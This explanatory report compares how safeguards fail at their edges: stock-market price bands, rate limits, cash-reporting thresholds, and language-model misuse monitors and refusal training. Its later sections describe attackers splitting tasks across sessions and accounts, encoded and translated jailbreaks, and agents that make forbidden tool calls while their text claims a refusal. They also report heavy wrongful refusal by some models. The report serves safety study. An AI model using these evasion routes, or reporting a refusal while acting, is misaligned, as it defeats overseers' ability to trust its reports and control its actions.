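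Most of them will hardly trade at night. In *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading*, Griffiths (2025), head of market structure at the exchange MEMX, reviewed overnight trading in April and May 2025 for the exchange. About 1,280 stocks and funds traded on an average night, with a median volume of 288 shares. When trading is this thin, the gap matters less often, but one careless order can more easily move the price a long way.

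The 7:45 p.m. price has its own weakness because it comes from the late session, which has no bands. Suppose a stock closes at $50 and someone sells 100 shares at $35 just before 7:45. The overnight lower band drops from $40 to $28. A stray trade can only widen the range, because each band uses the reference price that is further out. An exchange might cancel the trade as an obvious error, but perhaps not before it sends out the bands at 8:55 p.m. This exposure follows from the rule's arithmetic. The bands have only just taken effect, so there is no trading record yet to show whether anyone has exploited it.

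There is also no automatic pause at night, as there is during the day. Trading venues must have procedures that prevent trades outside the bands, but a stock can sit at its limit for hours. The listing exchange may declare a halt if it judges one necessary. The stock then stays closed for the rest of the night, because the exchanges doubted that enough people would be trading to hold a fair reopening auction.

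The exchanges describe this as a first phase. They expect to propose a second in time for use by the fourth quarter of 2027, with bands that move with prices and may be narrower. Their analysis of trades on Blue Ocean, a private venue that already traded at night, suggested the present bands would affect less than 0.1% of volume. However, Blue Ocean rejected orders more than 20% from its own reference price, so the data did not include the orders that a 20% band would block. The exchanges used trades near 18% as a substitute and acknowledged the limitation.

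### The weekday in one table

These rules together give the following table for a normal weekday from Monday to Thursday, in Eastern Time.

| Time | Hours | Bands on single stocks | Automatic pause | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight–4 a.m. | 4 | Fixed, 20% or wider | No | No |
| 4–9:30 a.m. | 5.5 | None | No | No |
| 9:30 a.m.–3:25 p.m. | 5 h 55 min | Moving, mostly 5% or 10% | Yes | At 7%, 13% and 20% |
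| 3:25–4 p.m. | 35 min | Moving, doubled for many stocks from 3:35 | Yes | At 20% only |
| 4–8 p.m. | 4 | None | No | No |
| 8–9 p.m. | 1 | Exchanges closed | – | – |
| 9 p.m.–midnight | 3 | Fixed, 20% or wider | No | No |

The regular bands cover 6.5 hours a day and the overnight bands cover 7. The exchanges close for 1 hour, which leaves 9.5 hours in the early and late sessions, or 41% of the 23 hours of trading, with neither bands nor circuit breakers. On Fridays the exchanges close at 8 p.m. and stay closed until Sunday evening.

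Before 6 December the exchanges traded for up to 16 hours a day, and the same 9.5 hours were not covered. Amendment 27 protected the new hours but left the old gap in place. Someone who checked only whether the new safeguard covered the new session would have found no gap.

Shares may trade during the closed hour, between 8 and 9 p.m., because people also trade them outside exchanges. The overnight trades in Griffiths' data start at 8, but the Amendment's hours begin at 9. If any private venue still trades in that hour, only its own limits apply. A table for a market with several kinds of venue therefore needs a column for the venue, or a separate table for each.

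### What remains in the early and late sessions

Nasdaq has some protections in place during the 9.5 hours, which it described in its application to trade overnight (Federal Register, 2026). Staff watch trading as it happens and can halt a stock. Members can ask the exchange to cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade. Brokers must warn customers that trading in these hours is riskier. But most of the SEC's main trading rules do not apply, including the ban on executing a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying.

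None of these measures automatically blocks a trade at a bad price. Surveillance and halts depend on someone noticing the problem, and a review comes after the trade. In regular hours the review process backs up the price bands, but Griffiths points out that it operates without them in the early and late sessions. He argues that preventing a bad trade is generally better than cancelling it afterwards. Cancellation also creates a problem for an honest trader on the other side, who may already have resold the shares.

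The exchanges admitted that the overnight bands may hold back justified price moves, but thought the protection was worth it when few people are trading. They decided against bands in the early session because they wanted prices to absorb company news. That is a good reason not to use bands fixed to the previous day's prices, but a weaker reason not to use bands that move with the market, which the exchanges already use during the day and expect to propose for the night. It also doesn't explain the gap from 4 to 8 p.m., though the same argument could apply because companies often publish results then.

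Griffiths reports a poll in which 74% of respondents wanted limit up-limit down to apply whenever exchanges are open. The respondents came from just over 20 firms, so the poll does not measure the view of the whole industry. It does suggest that some of the people the bands would constrain saw no obvious reason to exempt the early and late sessions.

The table shows where a manipulator would face no automatic limit, but not whether anyone exploits the 9.5 hours. People have many innocent reasons to trade then, such as news or a job that fills the day. In terms of the payoff model, thin markets can also make the gap expensive to reach, because a large order moves the price against the person placing it. A manipulator who wants the price to move may see that as an advantage. Showing that the limit influenced someone's choice to trade in those hours would require records of who traded, when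 and at what profit.

### When the reference price is missing

Every safeguard in the table compares a price with another price. If the second price is missing, the comparison cannot be made, even at an hour when the table shows coverage. The stall warning on the Airbus A330 had the same weakness when its airflow readings became invalid.

The market-wide breakers would have this problem if the exchanges simply extended their hours. According to Griffiths, nobody calculates and publishes the S&P 500 index outside regular hours, so a 7% fall in the index could not trigger a halt at 2 a.m. A night-time breaker would need a substitute, such as the price of SPY, a fund that tracks the index, but Griffiths warns that SPY may trade too thinly at night. Closing the gap would therefore require both changing the hours in the rule and dealing with the absence of an index at night.

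A single stock can start the main session without a reference price, and the bands can't be calculated until it has one. The opening auction on the listing exchange normally supplies the first reference price. If no auction takes place within five minutes, the average price of the trades in those five minutes is used instead. If there were no trades either, the first eligible trade after 9:35 a.m. sets the reference price.

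Suppose a thinly traded stock is worth about $50 and has not opened by 9:36, when a mistaken order trades at $30. That trade becomes the reference price. With 10% bands, the stock can now trade only between $27 and $33, which excludes the correct price. Buyers would probably bid at $33 and trigger a pause, after which an auction could restore a sensible price, but the process would take more than five minutes. Pauses are also more frequent near the opening. The first 15 minutes make up about 4% of the regular session but accounted for 17% of the trading pauses in 2025.

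On 24 January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions in many of its stocks, which it blamed on a manual error in setting up its disaster-recovery system. Prices swung sharply in the first minutes, and the exchange later cancelled thousands of trades. The episode shows how much depends on the auction, but it is only a partial example of missing price bands, because trading pauses, which need a band to trigger them, stopped dozens of the affected stocks. It was also a malfunction, and the traders who got strange prices had not gone looking for a gap.

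The plan treats a pause more strictly than an opening. After a pause, no venue may resume trading in a stock until the stock has price bands. This rule fails closed, which means it blocks an action when the safeguard lacks the information it needs. If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening the stock, the band at which the stock was stuck becomes the new reference price. The new bands can appear no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began, and they are three times as wide as usual for their first 30 seconds.

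Under their own rules, the exchanges also could not open at night until the systems that combine prices from all US exchanges were ready to run at those hours. The exchange 24X had permission in principle from November 2024 but had to wait for these systems. In case of further delay, the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief to 24X National Exchange LLC* (2026) would have let 24X start without the combined data in late January 2027, subject to conditions meant to make up for the missing data. EconoTimes reported that the data were available when trading began, so the exemption was not needed.

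Even when a reference price exists, it can be wrong. On 7 April 2025, amid alarm over tariffs, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia traded overnight between 5.3% and 10% below their 7:30 p.m. price. The trades were fairly close to one another but far from the reference. Griffiths calculated that a fixed 10% band on Tier 1 stocks would have blocked about 7% of the value traded overnight in the whole market, but nothing on a typical night. With a fixed reference price, a designer must either block such moves or set bands so wide that they let most errors through, as the 20% bands do.

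### Shenzhen: a limit that traders used

The US gaps described so far could be exploited, but the better evidence of actual exploitation comes from China, where economists obtained the trading records of individual accounts. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, studied the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, where most stocks could then rise or fall by no more than 10% a day from the previous close. Trading could continue at the limit price.

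Between 2012 and 2015, stocks closed at their upper limit 21,005 times. Large investors tended to buy on the day a stock hit the limit and sell the next day. The more they bought on the first day, the more the price later fell back. This reversal suggests that they were not simply recognizing good news early, because the gains should then have lasted.

The strategy is profitable because the price limit resets each day. Suppose a stock closed at 10 yuan yesterday. It can rise no higher than 11 today, but if it closes there, it can reach 12.10 tomorrow. If demand is strong enough to carry the price to 11.60, the limit still holds it at 11 today, and an investor who manages to buy at that price can sell at 11.60 in the morning, for a gain of about 5%. A large investor can also help create the demand by buying enough to push the stock to its limit, since the conspicuous rise can attract smaller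 investors overnight.

The gap lies in time as well as price. The limit blocks a trade at 11.60 today but permits it tomorrow. A rule meant to prevent excessive price moves therefore splits the move across two days, and a trader can profit by taking a position on the first day and closing it on the second.

Chinese rules barred investors from selling shares on the day they bought them, so the next day was the earliest any short-term trader could sell, and doing so is not suspicious in itself. Stocks that rise 10% also differ from other stocks in many ways that might attract large accounts. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at 119 stocks whose limit had tightened from 10% to 5%, the limit the exchange imposes on companies in financial trouble. A 5% gain in the same stock was unremarkable before the change but was the daily maximum afterward.

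They took the comparison to confirm that the limit itself encourages the behaviour. It is stronger evidence than the 21,005 closes alone because it compares each stock with itself. The comparison is imperfect because a stock placed under special treatment also gets an official warning label, which may change who wants to trade it. Still, records of what the same accounts did on consecutive days come much closer to proving exploitation than anything available for the US sessions without bands.

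### Do limits attract prices?

A limit might also change behaviour before the price reaches it. A trader who wants to sell and fears a halt has a reason to sell now, and if many do the same, they trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) uses a theoretical model to show how the prospect of a halt can lead traders to place their orders earlier and make prices more volatile.

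China's market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect in January 2016, is the most famous suspected case. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell through both levels. On 7 January it did so again within half an hour of the opening, reaching the second level within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the breaker the next day and said it had produced a magnet effect.

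The design made such a rush likely, because sellers knew after the first halt that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. But two days are weak evidence. Chinese shares were already falling, and nobody can know how far they would have fallen on 7 January without a breaker.

In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, triggering the US breakers each time. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index never reached the 13% threshold for a second halt on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other firms later concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. The next threshold was six points away instead of two, which gave sellers less reason to hurry. The two cases differed in many other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

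Evidence on price limits for single stocks is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found in minute-by-minute data from Taiwan that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit. Kim, Liu and Yang (2013), in *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness*, concluded from Chinese data that limits moderated temporary volatility and reduced abnormal trading. In the United States, studies by the exchanges and the SEC's economists found that limit up-limit down dampened volatility during its trial period, which is partly why the SEC made the plan permanent in 2019.

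These results conflict less than they appear to, because a limit can make some traders rush as the price rises toward it and still reduce the total movement. The designs also differ in how long they shut traders out. The Taiwanese and Chinese limits were fixed for the whole day, so a trader who missed the chance had to wait until the next day. A US stock that hits its band is usually trading normally again within 15 seconds, and after a pause it normally reopens within minutes, so traders who are shut out lose little time and have little reason to rush. Most limit states in 2025 ended without a pause, which fits this account but doesn't show whether prices accelerated on the way to the band. Checking that requires a statistical test for crowding near the threshold.

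The lesson for designers is more about how to space halts and how long to make them than about whether to have them. When the trigger for a long closure is set just beyond the trigger for a short one, people have a strong reason to trade before the second is reached.

### Trading that moves to another venue

A halt covers certain venues as well as certain hours. U.S. stock-market rules cover venues fairly well. A market-wide halt stops trading in listed stocks on every U.S. venue, and Nasdaq's options markets stop too. Amendment 27 binds every venue, including private ones, that trades listed stocks during the hours it covers. Before the amendment, private venues chose their own overnight limits. Many used 20%, so there was some protection, but it depended on each operator choosing to keep it.

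The single-stock bands do not cover every instrument tied to a share's price. They exclude options, rights and warrants, as well as stock perpetual futures, which crypto trading platforms offered in 2026. A stock perpetual future follows the price of a share but has no expiry date. Regular payments between its buyers and sellers keep its price close to the share's. Many of these platforms never close. If an exchange halts a stock, someone with access to such a platform can still bet on the stock's price there, because the halt does not apply to contracts elsewhere that follow the share.

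*The Influence of Daily Price Limits on Trading in Nikkei Futures* (Berkman and Steenbeek, 1998) provides some evidence that traders do move in this way. Nikkei share index futures traded in both Osaka and Singapore, and Osaka had the tighter price limits. The study found no magnet effect as prices neared the Osaka limit, but trading did shift towards Singapore. The two results may be connected, since traders who can continue elsewhere have less reason to rush to trade before the limit is reached. If so, the second market makes trading near the limit look calmer but also makes the limit less effective.

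The growth of overnight trading in US stocks is much weaker evidence of the same thing, because people can move to a less protected venue in large numbers for other reasons. The Associated Press put overnight trading at 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, and EconoTimes reported that overnight share volume on private venues in August was more than four times that of a year earlier. Geography explains part of the growth. Foreign account holders made up 37% of overnight share volume, compared with 10% in regular hours, and the American night falls during the working day in Asia.

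The same caution applies to perpetual futures. Trading in them during a halt shows an exposure, but showing exploitation would require evidence that trading in a contract jumps when its stock is halted, compared with equally turbulent moments when the stock keeps trading. Finding accounts that traded the stock just before the halt and the contract just after it began would be stronger evidence, but different companies hold those records, often in different countries, and no single regulator can count on seeing both.

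## Counting over windows: rate limits and split requests

Shenzhen's price limit reset each morning, so traders could spread one large move over two days. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a client may send in a given period, can have the same weakness on a scale of seconds. Websites use them to slow password guessing and to stop one client from overloading a server. Their coverage depends on how they measure the period and whose requests they count together.

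### A limit that resets on the clock

The simplest rate limit is a fixed window. The server keeps one counter per client and resets it to zero at the start of each minute. Suppose the limit is 100 requests a minute, and a client sends 100 at 2:00:59 and another 100 at 2:01:00. Neither minute contains more than 100, so the server accepts all 200 requests within two seconds. The web-hosting company Vercel gives this example and notes that the counter works as designed, so the burst is a gap, in this report's terms, rather than a malfunction.

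Some programs, such as the limits library documented in *Rate Limiting Strategies*, start the window at the client's first request instead of at a fixed clock time. This hardly helps, because under a limit of 100 requests per minute, a client can send one request, wait 59 seconds, send 99 more, and then send another 100 as soon as the next window opens.

How much the gap matters depends on the harm. A server that fails under 150 simultaneous requests needs protection from the burst, but the coding school Scrimba considers a fixed window of 100 requests defensible if the service can survive 200 at once. For password guessing, the total matters more than the timing. A limit of five guesses every ten minutes allows 720 a day, and exploiting the reset adds only five.

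### Three repairs

A sliding log stores the time of every accepted request and counts those from the past 60 seconds. The client that sent 100 requests at 2:00:59 has to wait until 2:01:59 to send more. The count is exact, but a limit of 5,000 requests an hour can require 5,000 entries per client. At eight bytes per entry, the logs for a million clients at that limit would fill 40 gigabytes.

A sliding counter needs only two numbers per client, the counts for the previous minute and the current one. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, explains how the internet company Cloudflare combines them:

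estimated rate = previous count × fraction of the current minute remaining + current count

One second after the reset, the client in the example has an estimated rate of 100 × 59/60 = 98.3, which leaves room for one more request. Scrimba measured 101 accepted requests in a similar test, compared with 200 for the fixed window and 100 for the log.

The formula assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spaced. If a client sent all 100 at the end of that minute, the formula discounts them too early. The client can then send 98 more by 2:01:59, so 198 requests pass in 60 seconds, though no longer in one burst. The estimate can also be too high. A client that sent 100 requests at 2:00:00 and none since has an estimated count of 98 at 2:01:01, when the true count is zero.

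Cloudflare checked the method on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources and found that it made the wrong decision on 0.003% of the requests. Three sources exceeded their limits without being blocked, all by less than 15%. The method worked well on this traffic, but these results don't put an upper bound on how far a client could exceed its limit by timing its requests to exploit the formula.

A token bucket holds up to b tokens and refills at r tokens a minute. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. In any t minutes, a client can send at most b + rt requests by using a full bucket plus the tokens added during that time. A bucket that holds 100 tokens and refills at 100 a minute can therefore admit 200 requests in one minute. To allow no more than 100 requests in any one-minute period, b + r must be at most 100, as with a capacity of 20 and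 a refill rate of 80 a minute.

That guarantee slows down honest clients. Appwrite, which makes tools for app developers, recommends token buckets for clients with legitimate short bursts, such as retries after a lost connection. But if the bucket's capacity is 20, a client that needs to send 50 requests must wait more than 20 seconds to send the last one. A fixed window with a limit of 50 gives the same guarantee and needs only one counter, but it limits a steady client to 50 requests a minute.

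| Design | Most in any 2 seconds | Most in any 60 seconds | Steady rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Fixed window of 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Sliding log of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sliding counter of 100 | 103 | Almost 200 | 100 |
| Token bucket, capacity 100, refill 100 | 103 | 200 | 100 |
| Token bucket, capacity 20, refill 80 | 22 | 100 | 80 |

### The unit of counting

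Every number in the table is per client, and the designer has to decide what counts as one client. Cloudflare's limiter counts by IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Other services count by account or by key, the code a program uses to identify itself. Someone with m accounts can send m times the limit, whichever of the six designs the service uses. In the payoff model, k is the cost of opening another account, which may be close to zero. Counting by address can also block honest users, because everyone in an office may share the same address.

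A rate limit should count requests by whatever the harm accumulates on. Guesses at one person's password all threaten the same account, so the site should count them per account, wherever they come from. Per-account counts will miss someone who tries one common password on thousands of accounts, so the site also needs to count failures across all accounts. Protecting a server from overload requires a cap on total traffic.

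Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, so they could train their own models on the answers. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a legitimate business customer. The average doesn't prove that the companies chose the number of accounts to stay under a limit, because Anthropic also restricts access by region, which gave them another reason to use false accounts.

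### Cash deposits below $10,000

US banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so anyone who wants to avoid a report has a reason to deposit less at a time. The IRS therefore requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, combines transactions across all of a bank's domestic branches, but only within one business day. Two deposits of $6,000 at different branches therefore require a report only if they are made on the same day and the bank knows they belong together. If the deposits are made at two different banks, neither bank can add them up.

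Congress dealt with the remaining gap by banning splitting. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal to cause or try to cause a bank not to file a report, for the purpose of evading the requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Because the ban depends on purpose, choosing a smaller amount doesn't avoid it. In the payoff model, the ban adds an expected penalty for exploiting the gap.

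But purpose is hard to establish from a list of deposits. A café that banks $9,500 every Friday may simply earn that much. NCUA (2025), the US regulator of credit unions, told institutions that amounts near $10,000 do not require a suspicious-activity report unless there is information that the customer designed them to evade reporting. The ban also relies on deterrence. A training process has no purpose to prove and can't be deterred by the threat of prison, so a software safeguard has to rely on better counting.

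Lowering the threshold makes splitting more work. FinCEN's *SWB GTO FAQs* (2026) explains that certain money-services businesses near the Mexican border had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more from 7 March to 2 September 2026. Keeping $9,000 below that threshold takes at least ten transactions instead of one. But a lower threshold also produces more reports on honest customers, and many existing reports already go unused. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, suggested reducing the number of reports, for instance by adjusting the threshold. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large reports combining unrelated people were not useful, so combining more transactions doesn't always improve detection.

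### Requests that pass one at a time

A classifier that judges each request to a language model separately can correctly find each one harmless and still pass a series whose combined purpose it would block, just as a bank that doesn't add deposits together can miss a large deposit split into small ones. Raising the classifier's input limit would not help, because the requests may arrive in different conversations.

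*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

The usual remedy is to give the classifier a memory. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) calls a classifier stateless if it computes its decision C(x) from the current request x alone, and stateful if it computes C(x, S), where S is a record of earlier requests that the classifier updates with each request.

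The designer again has to choose whether the record covers a conversation, an account or all customers. *Magnet* (2026) argues that the main weakness of current misuse detection is its lack of memory between sessions. It recommends tracking what a user has got the system to produce over time, separately from any judgement of intent. Banks similarly total a customer's deposits without first asking what the money is for.

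### Detecting a series in time

When a task is split up within a single conversation, monitors that read the whole conversation can recognize it well. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts, which included both split tasks and attacks through malicious text in an agent's tools. On split tasks, the monitors they propose reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning they rated a randomly chosen harmful transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one about 95% of the time.

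Timing was much worse, and all the monitors placed their flags poorly on split tasks. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the overall goal. In one transcript, an agent committed to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sent stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 1, before the agent had done anything wrong, or at message 71, after the data had been sent, would have earned no credit. A score for the complete transcript can therefore overstate how useful a monitor is for prevention.

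Brown and colleagues built a monitor for series of requests spread across accounts. Like an ordinary monitor, it gives every request a suspicion score, but it also groups the request with similar ones from all users. If the request is suspicious enough, or if enough moderate scores have built up in its group, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the current one. Most requests never reach this last step, so the monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

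They tested it on simulated traffic that mixed harmful series with benign conversations, and compared it with a standard monitor that used the same language model.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Series detected | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful traffic | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the harmful traffic | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
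| 100 times the harmful traffic | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the harmful traffic | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Memory helped in both settings, and the monitor detected attacks up to about 30% earlier in their course. But a series counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have done some of the work by then. A false alarm rate of 1.47% also means that about 400 of 27,200 benign conversations include a wrongful refusal, more than the 272 harmful conversations in a stream of that size. A real service may have a far smaller share of harmful traffic, which would raise the ratio of false alarms to harmful conversations.

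Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then attacked it for two months. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous examples could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to address both problems. Unexpectedly, they also found that the monitor caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variations of the same input across accounts. Because the monitor has a memory, a failed attempt can make the next one easier to detect, whereas it would have almost no consequence for the attacker against a stateless classifier.

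That advantage may not last against attackers who adapt, as *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* concludes about defences that group similar requests. Benign users also send similar requests, so similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) describes a more basic limit on monitors, whose value depends on how much of the shared history they can access. The same set of requests could come from one coordinated group or from several strangers, and a monitor may be unable to distinguish the two.

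### The privacy cost of memory

A monitor can compare today's request with last week's only if someone has kept last week's. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar defence, which retrieves related past requests before judging them, but leaves privacy and retention to be handled separately. These issues may determine whether a company that sells a model to banks and hospitals can use the defence. Many such customers had zero data retention, which means the AI company keeps neither their requests nor the model's answers. Safeguards compatible with zero data retention examined each interaction individually.

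On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping these customers' exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log records each access. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. The 30-day limit is also a counting window, so if a series of requests is spread evenly over two months, the record never holds more than about half of it. A longer window would hold more of the series but would also mean keeping every honest customer's data longer.

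Both companies have since looked for ways to track activity across interactions without holding readable copies of it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which the content stays with the customer, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across interactions, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's equivalent, which also keeps the data in storage the customer controls, entered public beta in November. Its alerts contain neither requests nor answers, and Anthropic's staff cannot review the conversations.

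These designs considerably reduce the loss of privacy, though automated systems still read the content and the customer still has to store it securely. They may also narrow the coverage. If the checks can compare requests only within one customer's storage, they will miss a series split between customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. That works well when a thief has stolen an employee's credentials or an agent has exceeded its instructions, but poorly if the people receiving the alert are the ones misusing the model.

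## Checking language-model safeguards across length, language and format

A monitor that keeps every request can still miss one in an unfamiliar form, and a model can also fail to refuse such a request. Developers can't list every way of phrasing a request, so they have to test a sample. They take requests that the model refuses in short English messages, change one thing at a time, such as the language or length, and check whether the model still refuses.

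The refusal rate alone can mislead in both directions. A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request still does little harm if it can't carry it out, so developers also need to measure its ability on similar harmless tasks. A model that refuses everything in Swahili has no gap there but is useless to Swahili speakers, so developers must also check how often it refuses harmless requests.

### Why abilities extend further than refusals

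A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a large and varied body of text. Later refusal training uses far fewer kinds of text. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that this leaves many inputs that the model can understand but has never learned to refuse, a problem it calls mismatched generalization. In the terms used here, every ability the model gains can enlarge H, the situations in which harm is possible, while C grows only if refusal training is extended to match.

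Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the best models. Both had learned a text encoding that computers use to transmit files, and both answered encoded requests that they refused in plain English. They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Attacks using these two weaknesses succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 adapted from the companies' own safety testing.

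Wei and colleagues expected that larger models would not solve the problem and might worsen it unless refusal training expanded with the models' abilities. Later measurements have confirmed that refusals often fail to carry over, but they also show that some developers have nearly closed the gap between languages and that models sometimes recognize harm without refusing.

### Languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages, sorted by how much text each language has on the web. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten most common languages, but only 43.9% in the six rarest, which included Khmer and Yoruba. They still answered most harmless requests in those six languages, so they had not simply lost the ability to respond.

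One explanation is that the models understood these languages too poorly to tell which requests were harmful. To test it, Aziz and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity h(x) at the end of a request x. They averaged it over harmful requests in the common languages (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N), and used the difference to define a harmfulness score:

s(x) = h(x) · v, where v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

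In most of the languages, including rare ones, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in rare languages than in common ones, so fewer of those in rare languages reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

This suggests a repair that needs few examples. Aziz and colleagues reset the threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, then strengthened or removed the harmfulness signal accordingly. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. Some harmful requests still got answers however much the researchers strengthened the signal, so a wrong threshold explains only part of the coverage gap.

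In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful requests into up to 60 languages and counted how often each model gave an unsafe answer. The rate varied widely among newer and larger models.

| Model | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers after translation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
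| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

In English-only tests, Olmo ties with GPT-OSS as the safest of the five models, but after translation it is the least safe. GPT-OSS covers every language partly by refusing many requests. Its wrongful-refusal rate of 31.8% is probably an overestimate, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. Qwen has almost no language gap and few wrongful refusals on these requests, so a model can have good coverage in many languages and still be useful.

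Translated requests can also miss local harms. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general terms with local ones, such as the name of an extremist group in that country. For most models this did not raise the average rate of unsafe answers, but it exposed some failures that the translated requests had not. *LSR* (2026) used requests written in four West African languages, with framings a native speaker might choose, and found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages.

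Translating a request takes an attacker almost no effort, so k in the payoff model is close to zero when the language model answers well in the other language.

### Speech and images

Studies disagree about whether safeguards weaken when requests are spoken. *RedVox* (2026) found that open models gave more harmful answers to spoken requests than to written ones. Even adding silence or noise to a written request raised the rate, by up to 20% for the model Voxtral. Voxtral's rate of harmful answers also reached 28% in Spanish and French, 15 points higher than in English. But *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that refusal rates fell little from text to audio. Without jailbreaks, every open model it tested refused more than 91% of harmful requests, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in clean audio (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%).

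The two benchmarks may disagree partly because they did not test all the same models, so it makes sense for developers to test the specific model they are working with. In *RedVox*, GPT-Realtime-2 was the safest model overall, but 9.9% of its responses were safe only because it had misunderstood the request. A later version that processes speech more accurately could lose that protection even if its refusal training stayed the same.

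Safeguards need separate tests on images, because a model processes a photograph of a written request differently from a recording of someone reading it aloud. Good test results on speech are therefore little evidence that a safeguard works on images.

### From chat to tool use

Agents act by making tool calls, which are structured commands to do things like look up a patient record or transfer money. A model may learn to write a refusal without learning to avoid making the call.

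Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matching requests with and without tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / all requests refused in chat

Under ordinary prompting, divergence ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its divergence could rise sharply if a developer trained it to use tools more readily.

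The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) addressed this in *Mind the GAP* by including requests that stated a goal without naming a tool. They tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with both jailbreaks and plain requests. All six sometimes refused in words after making a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorized. The scoring was strict, since in most settings any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. Still, a monitor that read only the final messages would have recorded those 219 cases as refusals.

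In Gupta's experiment, safety instructions reduced the divergence from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but Qwen3-14B's remained at 39%, down from 63%. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that checked each call and blocked forbidden ones. It reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often, so preventing leaks depended on the software catching those calls.

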